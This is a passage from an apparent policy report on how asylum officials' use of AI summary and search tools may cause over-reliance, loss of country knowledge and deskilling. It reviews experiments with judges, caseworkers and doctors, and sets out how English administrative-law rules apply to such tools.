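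*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties. Judges decided without a hearing, using the charges, an officer's statement of a paragraph or two, and any criminal history they chose to look up. This is closer to how an asylum official works from a file, since nobody was there to argue with the judge or answer questions.

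The published counts make it possible to compare how often judges released people without cash bail:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, score favoured release | 85% | 89% |
| Wisconsin, score favoured cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah, score favoured release | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, score did not favour release | 15% | 16% |

In Wisconsin, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75% when the judge had, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5). Seeing the recommendation changed some decisions, but the judge still departed from it in about a quarter of cases.

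The judge's decisions did not become more accurate. Measuring that took some ingenuity, because nobody can observe how a person who was kept in jail would have behaved if released. Let $a$ be the share of all cases in which the judge released someone who then offended, $b$ the share in which the judge released someone who did not, and $q$ the unknown share of all arrested people who would not offend if released. The judge errs by releasing people who offend or by imposing bail on people who would not have, so the error rate is

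$$a+(q-b).$$

Random assignment makes $q$ the same, on average, with and without the score. It cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{change in error rate}=(a_1-a_0)-(b_1-b_0),$$

where 1 marks cases with the score and 0 cases without it. Everything on the right can be counted in court records. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change.

They also estimated that if the court had simply followed the score, it would have made more mistakes than the judge did in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, largely by demanding bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. Overriding this score was therefore often right. A low rate of agreement with a tool shows under-reliance only if the tool is better than the person.

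The Utah judges are harder to assess. They were much stricter than the score recommended, and even when they saw it, they refused simple release to about 72% of the people it favoured releasing. Of the people who received cash bail against the recommendation in front of the judge, 14.8% were rearrested for a new crime within two years. This is weak evidence that many could safely have been released, because some spent part of the two years in jail, where they could not be rearrested. Imai and colleagues also point out that the score answers only part of the judge's question, because it predicts what a person will do if released but not whether bail would change that. A dialect score has the same limitation in an asylum case, since it assesses how an applicant speaks, not what would happen to them on return.

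### Language models in court

The largest trial of a language model with judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a RAG tool that searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes and passes the ten best-matching passages to a GPT-4 model. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. Of these, 1,197 received the tool and six evening classes on how to use it and verify its output, 180 received the tool and a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course.

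Districts where about a fifth of judges had the tool and the targeted training resolved roughly 6.3% more cases in 2024 than they otherwise would have. Appeals per resolved case fell very slightly. The researchers also had GPT compare judgments each judge wrote before and after the courses. It chose the later one in about 59% of pairs from the trained group and 42% from the group without the tool. GPT may be biased towards text that a GPT model helped to write, although two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices about 71% of the time.

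These results are good evidence that the tool saved judges time, but much weaker evidence about over-reliance, because nobody planted errors or checked how often the judges accepted wrong answers. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) notes that the researchers did not report hallucination rates. Appeal rates are also a poor way to detect a small increase in serious mistakes. If the tool caused one extra serious mistake in every 500 cases and one in ten of those mistakes led to an appeal, the appeal rate would rise by 0.2 per 1,000 cases, against an average above 15. Too little time has passed to see how often higher courts overturn the decisions.

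The chat logs show more directly how judges used the tool. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for an explanation of law, procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the outcome and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the judging by asking the model which decision was right, or by requesting reasoning or a draft order with little guidance. Judges could still reject the model's answers, so these prompts are better evidence of an opportunity for over-reliance than of over-reliance itself. Targeted training led judges to use the tool more for summarising and improving text, and less for open legal questions, where answers are harder to verify.

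Some judges elsewhere have failed to check. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants found that they contained nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and made-up quotations. These cases show that the problem occurs but not how often, since they came to light only because someone on the losing side read the rulings closely.

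### Reviewing a file with citations

An experiment in California tested a task closer to an asylum official's review of a case file. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant does not respond, the court can give a default judgment for the company, but staff must first check that the company's papers meet a list of legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each file, which averages about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

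The researchers then built a tool that checks each requirement, makes a recommendation and highlights the supporting passage in the original file. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching, where errors fell by as much as 62%.

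Worledge and colleagues regard this as a conservative test because court staff have less time than the students had, and so might gain more from the help. Court staff could also gain less, since those with four minutes per file may not open the highlighted passages.

The tool has a large advantage over an asylum summary because the law specifies what every file must contain. If a file lacks a sworn declaration, the program can report the gap. No statute lists the facts that Yusuf's interview should contain, so a program cannot detect that the identity of the committee's members is missing. Asylum tools could use a checklist for some things, such as whether the interviewer asked about state protection or about living elsewhere in the country. That would catch an unasked question but not a misunderstood phrase.

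Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints, some with AI-written summaries and some with AI highlighting of the original text. Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The students were reading new material, so their results are a better guide for an official taking over someone else's case than for one refreshing her memory of an interview.

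### Advice that people leave unused

People given a good tool may not use it much. Pakistani judges who received JudgeGPT with only the general course logged in about 10 times each on average, while those with targeted training logged in about 56 times. Both groups had the same software, but many judges in the first evidently did not find it worth the trouble. A similar pattern appeared among 91 American legal aid lawyers who tried AI tools in a field study by Chien and Kim. Those who received personal support reported better results, according to the news site AI World.

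Nava PBC, a company that builds digital services for governments, describes a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for public benefits. They answered hypothetical client questions, some with a chatbot's suggested answer. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. But use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in real work. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarises the trial more cautiously, saying that such chatbots help caseworkers with factual questions "when they are accurate".

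Lawyers can also rate a document lower because they think a language model wrote it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 lawyers and law students rated legal documents labelled as the work of a person or of a language model, and preferred those they believed a person had written. An asylum official with the same prejudice might dismiss an accurate machine translation of the radio article about Yusuf's valley, leaving him worse off than if she had trusted it.

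Other lawyers are sceptical for good reasons. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a commercial RAG tool. The main failures included invented or incorrect references, incomplete answers and a poor grasp of legal nuance. The paper also cites a separate interview study in which 85% of public defenders doubted, for much the same reasons, that AI could reliably verify research. Whether that doubt is under-reliance depends on how well the tools perform on the defenders' own questions.

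### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the tools provide different things. A bail score or a prediction about a teacher is advice, which a decision-maker can weigh against the view they already have. A summary or search result supplies the material from which they form that view. The Wisconsin judge could disagree with "cash bail" after hearing from the defence, but an official who reads only that farmers elect the water committees has no basis for disagreeing. Most of the reassuring field evidence concerns advice, so it probably understates the risk from information tools.

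Experience with the specific task also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others used paid online workers, who had little reason to be careful, or gave experts an unfamiliar task. The few studies that found automation bias in experts doing familiar work found much weaker evidence of it.

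This is only partly encouraging for asylum officials. The doctors in Pakistan described earlier were working in their own field, and planted errors still lowered their diagnostic scores considerably. Expertise protects people when they know something that the tool has got wrong. An official who has decided a thousand claims and knows refugee law thoroughly may still know little about who controls the water in one valley.

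De-Arteaga and colleagues propose another explanation, that people tend to over-rely on machines for diagnosis, where somebody can in principle know the right answer, but distrust machines that forecast human behaviour. The evidence is mixed. In the survey of explainable AI, most of the studies that found automation bias involved forecasts. Asylum decisions require both diagnosis and forecasting, since the official has to decide what happened to the applicant and what would happen if they went back.

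Whether people can see a tool's errors probably explains more. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on an algorithm less after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. But people can react only to mistakes they notice. An official may stop trusting a tool within a week because it misspells village names, even though the misspellings rarely affect a decision. She may trust another tool for years because its prose is clean, even though it omits local facts without indicating that it has done so. The same office can then rely too little on the first tool and too much on the second.

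Time pressure is a plausible cause of over-reliance, but none of the trials with judges or caseworkers described here tested this by randomly varying how long people had. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the Allegheny workers did well partly because they had time to look at the underlying records. The Los Angeles court attorneys have four minutes for 55 pages, which is too little time to read a file properly, with or without software.

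The effort required also affects whether people depart from an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close "mandatory" reports but still closed about a third of them. The approval rule probably discouraged some closures.

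A rule like that also pushes decisions in one direction. Allegheny's rule made it harder to leave a child uninvestigated than to investigate a family needlessly, a bias that a child-welfare agency might well choose. If an asylum authority required officials to justify granting a claim that a tool had marked as doubtful, granting it would take more work, and wrongful refusals would become more likely. Requiring the same explanation for every decision would avoid that but take longer.

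### The experiment nobody has published

As of December 2026, no published experiment has given asylum decision-makers country information with planted errors and measured how the errors changed their decisions. The closest evidence comes from studies of bail judges, call screeners, law students and benefits caseworkers. It suggests that over-reliance in asylum work is likely enough to be a concern, but it cannot be used to estimate how often over-reliance occurs.

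Testers would first have to decide which answers are correct. The bail researchers could observe what released people did, so the unknown part of the error rate cancelled out. Asylum outcomes are harder to observe, because a person who receives protection does not face the danger at home, and governments rarely find out what happened to the people they return. Testers would have to rely on specialists in the region, who might disagree about cases near the threshold.

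Testers would need to plant errors about the country as well as the claimant's account, because an official can check a summary against the transcript but may have nothing to check a search result against. Some errors should make a claim look weaker than it is, and others stronger. If every error favoured refusal, an official who distrusts all claimants would seem to be following the tool, even though she would have refused anyway. Testers could also attach the same faulty passage to claimants of different nationalities, to see whether officials check it more carefully for some nationalities than for others.

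In Yusuf's case, testers could leave the radio article out of some officials' search results. Before anyone made a decision, the testers would record how many officials in each group wanted to ask him who sits on the water committee.

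## How knowledge of places and people is lost

An information tool can leave an official with less contextual knowledge in two ways. In a single case, search results can shape what she asks, so that facts outside those results never enter the file. Over months and years, staff who read fewer full reports may learn less about the countries they deal with, so fewer people in the office would notice missing information. There is evidence for parts of both processes, but nobody has measured either from start to finish.

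### From a search to an interview

Suppose the official preparing to interview Yusuf knows from his screening record that he fell out with a water committee. She asks the search tool what risks farmers in the north face in such disputes. The search has none of the retrieval faults described earlier and returns three accurate points from the CPIN. She turns each point into a question for the interview.

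| General point in the CPIN | Her question | Yusuf's reply | What stays out of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected committees collect a small fee | Why did he not pay? | He did not want them to have his money | The fee pays for a militia |
| Police deal with disputes between farmers | Did he report the threat? | No, it would have done no good | The commander is an ally of the governing party |
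| Most people can move safely to the capital | Did anyone threaten him there? | No | He hid indoors for the whole month |

Yusuf's replies are all true and all consistent with a private quarrel. He mentions the men with rifles, but the official asks only whether he told the police, because state protection is next on her list. The finished transcript matches the CPIN, so even a careful check of a summary against the transcript would not reveal the militia's involvement.

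Interview scripts can narrow an interview in the same way, even without AI. Over 80% of the decision-makers who answered the inspectorate's survey found semi-scripted interview guides helpful, particularly for filling gaps in their training. But Tuckett reports signs in case files that some interviewers were not listening to applicants. Between October 2024 and June 2025, nearly 18% of completed interviews needed a further interview, compared with 2.1% at the time of the 2021 inspection. Part of the rise comes from a two-hour target that did not exist in 2021, because the figure includes interviews that ran out of time. The Home Office says officials can now take up to three hours where necessary.

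A search tool may narrow interviews too, though this is an inference. It might narrow them more than a script does, because an answer to the official's own question looks like research into the particular claim, or less, because she can ask the tool something else. The Home Office could check whether it does by comparing the questions officials put to APS with the questions they then ask applicants.

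Software could also broaden an interview. ACCORD suggests a tool that reads an interview transcript and proposes questions for country research. Given Yusuf's transcript, it might well propose researching why people collecting an irrigation fee carry rifles. The tool would help most if used during a break in the interview.

Sometimes the missing knowledge is the meaning of one word. In a 2025 essay on the Home Office tools, Melwani, who has worked at a human rights law firm, describes a Somali client whom militiamen called "langaap", a slur that roughly means "minority". A summary saying that the men insulted him would be accurate but would omit the evidence of why they attacked him, which could decide whether he is a refugee. *Raising the Bar*, by the European Network on Statelessness, cites Asylos's advice that researchers learn the local names for stateless groups and what those names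 imply. That advice is easier to follow for "langaap", which is obviously foreign, than for "water committee", which an official thinks she already understands.

### Who has the discretion

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that front-line officials such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively make policy. Rules cannot anticipate every case, and supervisors cannot watch every encounter, so what the public receives depends on the official's judgement. Lipsky also observed that officials with too many clients and too little time cope by sorting people into familiar types. Discretion allows an official to ask about the rifles, but it also allows her to treat Yusuf's claim as a water dispute, even when no software is involved.

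Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that computers had taken much of this discretion away from officials. In the Dutch agencies they examined, which handled student grants and traffic fines, officials first worked through forms on a screen, and later the computer made most decisions itself. The people who designed the system and translated the law into code then made the important choices.

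Asylum casework has not gone that far, because an official still decides each claim and the legal test requires far more judgement than a speeding fine does. But people who will never meet Yusuf now make some of the choices that officials used to make, when they select documents for APS and write the prompt for ACS.

Central design has advantages. A good prompt improves every summary at once, and officials left to themselves differ for bad reasons as well as good ones. However, an office also learns from the fact that its staff ask different questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 people from Yusuf's valley claim asylum, each with a different official, and that each official independently has a probability $p$ of asking who sits on the committee. The chance that at least one of them asks is

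$$1-(1-p)^{40}.$$

Suppose each of an office's 40 officials independently has a 10% chance of hearing about a particular militia in her interviews. The chance that at least one of them hears about it is then about 99%. If a shared tool sends them all into their interviews with the same three points, and each official's chance falls to 1%, the chance that anyone in the office hears about the militia falls to about 33%. An individual official would hardly notice the change, since she would probably have missed the militia anyway.

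### How a gap persists

Hearing about the militia helps other claimants only if the official passes it on. The official can do this by sending a question to the Home Office's country researchers, whose reply is added to the collection that APS searches, where later officials can find it. If APS gives an immediate answer about elected committees, officials may send fewer requests, and the collection could stop growing where it has the least information. The Home Office has not published the number of requests before and after it gave APS to all asylum officials in July 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether requests have fallen.

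Past claims also influence what the researchers study. ILPA (2017), the professional association of UK immigration lawyers, told the borders inspector that Home Office country reports "tend to follow rather than lead", covering a risk only once people start claiming asylum because of it. If officials record all 40 claims from the valley as irrigation disputes, the researchers will have little reason to investigate a militia. They will leave the paragraph on water committees unchanged, and the tool will keep returning it.

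An appeal can break this circle, because a lawyer may bring in an expert on the region and the judge may accept that the committee is a front. But even if Yusuf wins, the office that refused him might not find out. Tuckett found that the Home Office had been unable, since changing its casework system, to give decision-making units data on the outcomes of appeals against their decisions. The Home Office expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

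AI can also introduce errors while researchers are writing the notes. In June 2026 the borders inspectorate published expert reviews of Home Office information on Afghanistan and Colombia. According to EIN's *Home Office country information on Afghanistan and Colombia examined*, the Colombia reviewer, Robert Karl, found that two web links in a CPIN had come through ChatGPT and that ChatGPT seemed to have invented three cited sources, though he considered the sources generally good. The Home Office agreed that it should declare its use of AI, but not that it should explain the details. An invented source in a CPIN is particularly hard to detect through a search tool, because the tool would correctly cite the CPIN, a real government document.

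Officials were moving away from long reports before they had these tools. *Report on the UK Home Office's production and use of COI*, which the inspectorate published in January 2018, found that the department had made its country products shorter and more specific after consulting their users. Inspectors also wanted asylum decision-makers to be trained in using country information. Melwani fears that with a chatbot, "critical reading gives way to uncritical prompting". That is plausible, but Melwani is arguing from experience of asylum cases, not from measurements of how officials read.

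### What studies of deskilling have found

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. It compared colonoscopies done before the software was introduced with those done without it afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative fall of about a fifth.

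The Hospitalist reports that the doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Some of that difference between centres could be chance, since unusually high rates tend to drop towards the average when measured again. Workload is another possible explanation. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software.

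A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
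|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced, but the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

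The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors used the software for some patients and not others during the same period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once people go back to working alone. Like the Polish doctors, asylum officials have software to help them only some of the time. They use APS where CPINs exist but have to work without it when a claimant comes from a country the notes do not cover, which is when they most need to be able to do research.

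A tool might prevent beginners from developing skills, or it might help teach them. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with detection software later did better when working independently. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. Such software could plausibly teach, because a box around a polyp shows a trainee what to look for.

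Two randomised experiments with language models are less encouraging. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and scored 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

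### How far this applies to casework

The colonoscopy studies are a weak guide to asylum work because they concern a visual skill that doctors had already mastered, and polyps look much alike from one patient to another. Knowing a country requires many separate facts and a sense of when a general statement is likely to be wrong. Doctors also learn from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, whereas asylum officials rarely learn whether they were right.

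The programming experiment is a closer comparison, because it tested adults who had to complete an unfamiliar task and could let a tool do part of it. But it was short, and it compared people who used an assistant with people who had to work things out for themselves. An official without APS might not work anything out. She could learn more from ten short, accurate answers than from skimming one page of a long CPIN, but less than from reading the whole note.

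No published study has tested what caseworkers know about a country before and after they start using such a tool. The Home Office could test new recruits fairly cheaply by randomly assigning half of them to write their first 20 decisions from full CPINs and the other half to write theirs using APS. Six months later, both groups would answer questions about those countries without the tool and plan an interview for a claim like Yusuf's.

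### Staff who leave before they become experts

Deskilling matters less if officials leave before they acquire the skill. Tuckett reports that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual attrition rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the job. The Home Office says attrition was higher in 2021. The tools cannot have caused this turnover, because only the small pilot groups had them for most of that period.

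The 11 months describe the people who left, and not everyone in the job. In a workforce of constant size, the average stay is one divided by the annual rate of departure:

$$\frac{1}{0.422}\approx 2.4\text{ years}.$$

The Home Office's workforce was not constant, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that many people leave within a year or so while a smaller group stays much longer.

An official who leaves early would probably never have gained the expertise that a search tool replaces. Suppose, with invented figures, that she spends three of her 11 months in training and then decides three claims a week. She will decide about 100 claims before she leaves. If 5% come from Yusuf's country, she will see five, and if one in ten of those comes from the north, she will probably never see a claim from there. She may also get little help from colleagues. In the inspectorate's survey, 44%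 of decision-makers had received no mentoring, and 39% had been given no time to consolidate their interview training before interviewing applicants. A search tool that works reasonably well could easily be better than relying on so little experience and support.

If 42.2% of staff left every year regardless of how long they had served, 19 out of 100 recruits would remain after three years. The office depends on the few who stay to mentor beginners and check their decisions. If they had spent their first year working from generated answers, fewer of them might know which subjects the CPINs leave out. Managers might also feel less pressure to keep experienced staff if new recruits could produce decisions quickly with the tool.

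That last effect could just as easily be the opposite. About 70% of the decision-makers surveyed wanted to leave within a year, and their reasons included stress and exhaustion. If a tool removed tedious searching, some of them might stay longer and have more time to learn about a country, even if they read less of the material themselves.

The tool probably helps the many officials who leave early but puts at risk the learning of the few who stay, whose knowledge is harder for an office to replace. How managers allocate cases may matter more than either effect. If the official in the example took claims only from Yusuf's country, she would decide about 100 in the same eight months, including about ten from the north. She could use APS for all of them and still have a good chance of noticing that people from one valley speak oddly about their water committee.

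### Places and groups with few sources

Even an expert who reads everything is limited by what researchers have collected, and the Home Office writes CPINs mainly for countries with many applicants. Open Rights Group argues that a tool that draws on such a narrow collection disadvantages people whose claims fall outside common patterns. This disadvantage is likely, although nobody has compared results for common and unusual claims.

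Language is another limit. In 2018 David Bolt, then the borders inspector, found that the Home Office relied too heavily on English-language sources and sometimes gave them "more weight than they merit", according to Civil Service World's *Home Office rebuked on translation services for asylum decisions*. Bolt later recommended that the department do enough research, including in other languages, to make sure that an "absence of evidence" in its reports was not a gap in its knowledge. The Home Office rejected this on grounds of cost in its *Response to an inspection of country of origin information* (2020). It said that demand for country information was potentially limitless and that it could not commit to further expanding its research team, which was about to reach 20 people. But it acknowledged that readers might take silence on a point as evidence that nothing had happened.

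EIN reports that the share of Afghan applicants who received a positive initial decision fell from 98% in the year to March 2024 to 44% a year later. The fall appeared to coincide with new Home Office country notes (CPINs), though the timing does not prove that the notes caused it. The independent reviewer, Kauthar Menhal, praised the research in the notes but found that reliable sources were scarce. She questioned the Home Office's reluctance to use some older sources, because a lack of recent reports does not mean that a problem has gone away.

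A report can also describe a place but leave out its connections to the rest of the country. Karl, the Colombia reviewer, noted that local criminal groups often have links to larger organisations and to the state, so someone threatened in one area can also be in danger in another. The commander in Yusuf's valley could have similar links.

### What translation and wider search can add

AI could fill some of these gaps. ACCORD proposes adding machine-translated local news and automatic transcripts of radio and video to country-information databases. Civil Service World reports that the Home Office used to decide case by case whether a translation was worth the money. Machine translation is now so cheap that cost is a much weaker reason for leaving a source out. A team of 20 could never read the local press of every region that asylum seekers come from, but software could screen it and pick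 out a few articles a week for a human translator to check.

This could add more local knowledge than the tools take away, particularly for regions the Home Office has never studied closely. However, nobody has yet measured that gain, and APS does not currently offer it because it searches only the department's own documents.

A wider search cannot find what nobody has recorded. People in Yusuf's valley avoid naming the militia and write "water committee" instead, so even a perfect translation would not name it. Reports from some places also stop for a time, as they did from Afghanistan during the internet blackout of October 2025.

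The spread of AI-generated text online also creates more material to check. ACCORD's 2025 blog post *Up and down (and up?) the AI hype cycle* reports that the main difficulty for the organisation's researchers used to be getting access to information, and is increasingly judging whether it is true. An official who does not know a region may be unable to tell a real local radio station from a website that copies or invents its stories. ACCORD therefore wants tools to label machine-translated sources clearly and let users exclude them, though deciding which ones to exclude also takes some knowledge of the region.

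## What courts require of a decision-maker who used a tool

English courts hold an official to the same rules about how she reaches a decision whether she reads a transcript, a colleague's memo or a language model's summary. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson that Open Rights Group published in March 2026, sets out most of these rules. Judges developed them with human decision-makers in mind, and no published UK judgment has yet applied them to ACS or APS.

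A claimant can enforce the rules through judicial review, in which a judge asks whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. Most people whose claims the Home Office refuses can instead appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge decides the claim afresh. If Yusuf wins there, it no longer matters to him that an official misread his file. Judicial review matters more when a claimant has no right of appeal, for example because the Home Office has certified the claim as clearly unfounded, or when somebody challenges the use of a tool in general. Both routes may change. Amnesty UK has warned, in a piece carried by EIN, that the government's Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions.

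### Deciding for oneself

An official who has a discretion must use it, and one who will not listen to new arguments unlawfully "fetters" it. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the government had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25 each. This excluded a company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy because officials had remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

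On that reasoning, an official may start from a tool's answer as long as she stays open to other evidence. She would fetter her discretion if she read about the men with rifles but still recorded an irrigation dispute simply because the summary described it that way. The rule against fettering does not cover anchoring, so she would not breach it if she considered the rifles and concluded that they were part of a quarrel over fees, even if the summary had influenced her conclusion.

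A related rule stops a decision-maker from handing the power to somebody else. In *Lavender* (1970), the planning minister refused a company permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge held that the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. In *Shahid* (2015), a case about a prisoner's long segregation, the UK Supreme Court held that anyone with a statutory power must exercise it with independent judgement.

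Asylum officials can lawfully decide on the Home Secretary's behalf because the Court of Appeal accepted in *Carltona* (1943) that civil servants may use their minister's powers. That exception covers the minister's own staff, so it does not obviously extend to a decision that software has in substance made. ACS and APS do not issue decisions, but *Lavender* suggests that a court would not accept an official's signature as proof that the official made the decision if the official had let a tool's output settle the result.

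### Weighing the evidence

In *Karanakaran*, the Court of Appeal held that asylum decision-makers must take everything material into account. Courts have already considered decisions based on summaries written by people. In *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian mining company had written to the government to correct a mistake about the location of a uranium deposit. Officials left the correction out of their brief to the minister deciding who should get the land. The High Court of Australia held that the minister had failed to consider something he was required to consider, even though nobody had drawn it to his attention.

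In *National Association of Health Stores* (2005), the Court of Appeal in England rejected the idea that the law treats a minister as knowing whatever civil servants know. A minister can decide from a briefing, but the briefing has to contain everything legally relevant.

These cases are probably the closest guide to ACS. An official can lawfully use a summary, but if she reads nothing else, she has failed to consider any evidence it leaves out, such as the night visit. The Open Rights Group opinion adds that the Home Office could not defend such a decision by saying that the model had processed the whole transcript, because the human decision-maker has to consider the evidence.

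Officials must also take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information, as the House of Lords held in *Tameside* (1976), a dispute over a council's plans for its schools. Courts give officials wide discretion over how much to investigate and generally intervene only if no reasonable official would have thought the investigation sufficient.

An official who never asked Yusuf who sits on the water committee might well pass that test, since nothing in the CPIN suggested that the answer mattered. Her position would be weaker if he had mentioned the rifles and she had not followed up. It would be weaker still if she had read only APS's answer, because the Home Office tells officials to open the full CPIN.

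### Mistakes of fact

A mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful. The leading case, *E* (2004), was itself about country information. Two asylum seekers, from Egypt and Afghanistan, had lost their appeals, and each wanted the tribunal to consider reports on his country that had appeared after the hearing but before the tribunal issued its decision. The Court of Appeal set four conditions for this kind of challenge:

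- The decision-maker was mistaken about an existing fact, which can include whether evidence on a point was available.
- The correct fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable.
- The claimant and his advisers were not responsible for the mistake.
- The mistake played a material part in the reasoning, though not necessarily a decisive one.

Suppose the summary states that nobody threatened Yusuf, and the refusal letter repeats this. The transcript proves that he described a threat, so he meets the conditions fairly easily. He would have much more trouble challenging the CPIN's description of elected committees. Who runs the committee in his valley is contentious and hard to verify, and the Home Office could say that he was responsible for the misunderstanding because he never explained what he meant. This ground therefore works much better for errors about what the claimant said than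 for gaps in contextual knowledge.

### The claimant's chance to answer

Decision-makers usually have to tell a person the main points against them in time for the person to respond. The House of Lords established this in *Doody* (1993), where prisoners serving life sentences wanted to know how the Home Secretary had decided their minimum terms. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Home Office had refused people permanent residence because the earnings they declared to the tax authority did not match those in their immigration applications. The Court of Appeal held that officials should have told the applicants they were suspected of dishonesty, and considered their explanations, before deciding.

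If an official doubts Yusuf because APS describes committees in the north as peaceful, she can put the point to him at the interview. But the software produces a case summary from the finished transcript, so Yusuf may not learn of a mistake in the summary until he gets the refusal letter.

The Home Office could argue that the summary is an internal working note, like an official's own notes, which claimants do not see. Norris made roughly this argument when he told Parliament that adding AI had not changed the department's practice of withholding such details. The argument has some force when an official uses the summary only to navigate a transcript that she then reads.

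It has less force when the summary contributes to the decision. In *Eisai* (2008), NICE, the body that advises on which medicines the health service should fund, had relied on a computer model of a dementia drug's cost-effectiveness. It gave the manufacturer a version that the company could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working copy, because the company could not otherwise test the result. Yusuf needs far less than that, since one page of text would let him point out that the rifles are missing.

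### Giving reasons

Asylum refusals come with written reasons, which courts read closely. In *YH (Iraq)* (2010), the Court of Appeal expected decision-makers' reasoning to show that they had properly taken into account every factor that might help the applicant. A refusal letter that discusses irrigation fees at length but never mentions the night visit would be hard to defend, even if the official had read about the visit.

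This duty gives Yusuf his best protection against an omission in the summary, because he can see the letter and he knows what he told the interviewer. But it works only if the letter fairly records what the official considered. A language model can turn a transcript into fluent paragraphs that address every point, including points the official never considered. If officials use software to draft their letters, a complete set of reasons becomes a weaker sign that anybody weighed the evidence.

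### Fitting automation bias into these rules

Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that courts could deal with automation bias under existing law. An official who acts on a tool's prompt and ignores everything else may have failed to consider something relevant. If she uses an output for a decision it wasn't meant to support, she may have considered something irrelevant or made a mistake of fact. Following the output without thought could amount to fettering her discretion, and relying on it too heavily could breach the duty of inquiry.

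Kazim and Tomlinson then distinguish two kinds of case. In the first, the court need not consider the bias. If the refusal ignores the night visit, Yusuf can argue that the official overlooked relevant evidence, whether the oversight was caused by a summary, illness or a heavy workload. In the second, the claim depends on the bias itself. In their example, a system sorts cases by risk and everyone it marks as high risk receives an adverse decision. A court would have to find out whether officials had come to depend on the marking, which they call "very complex territory".

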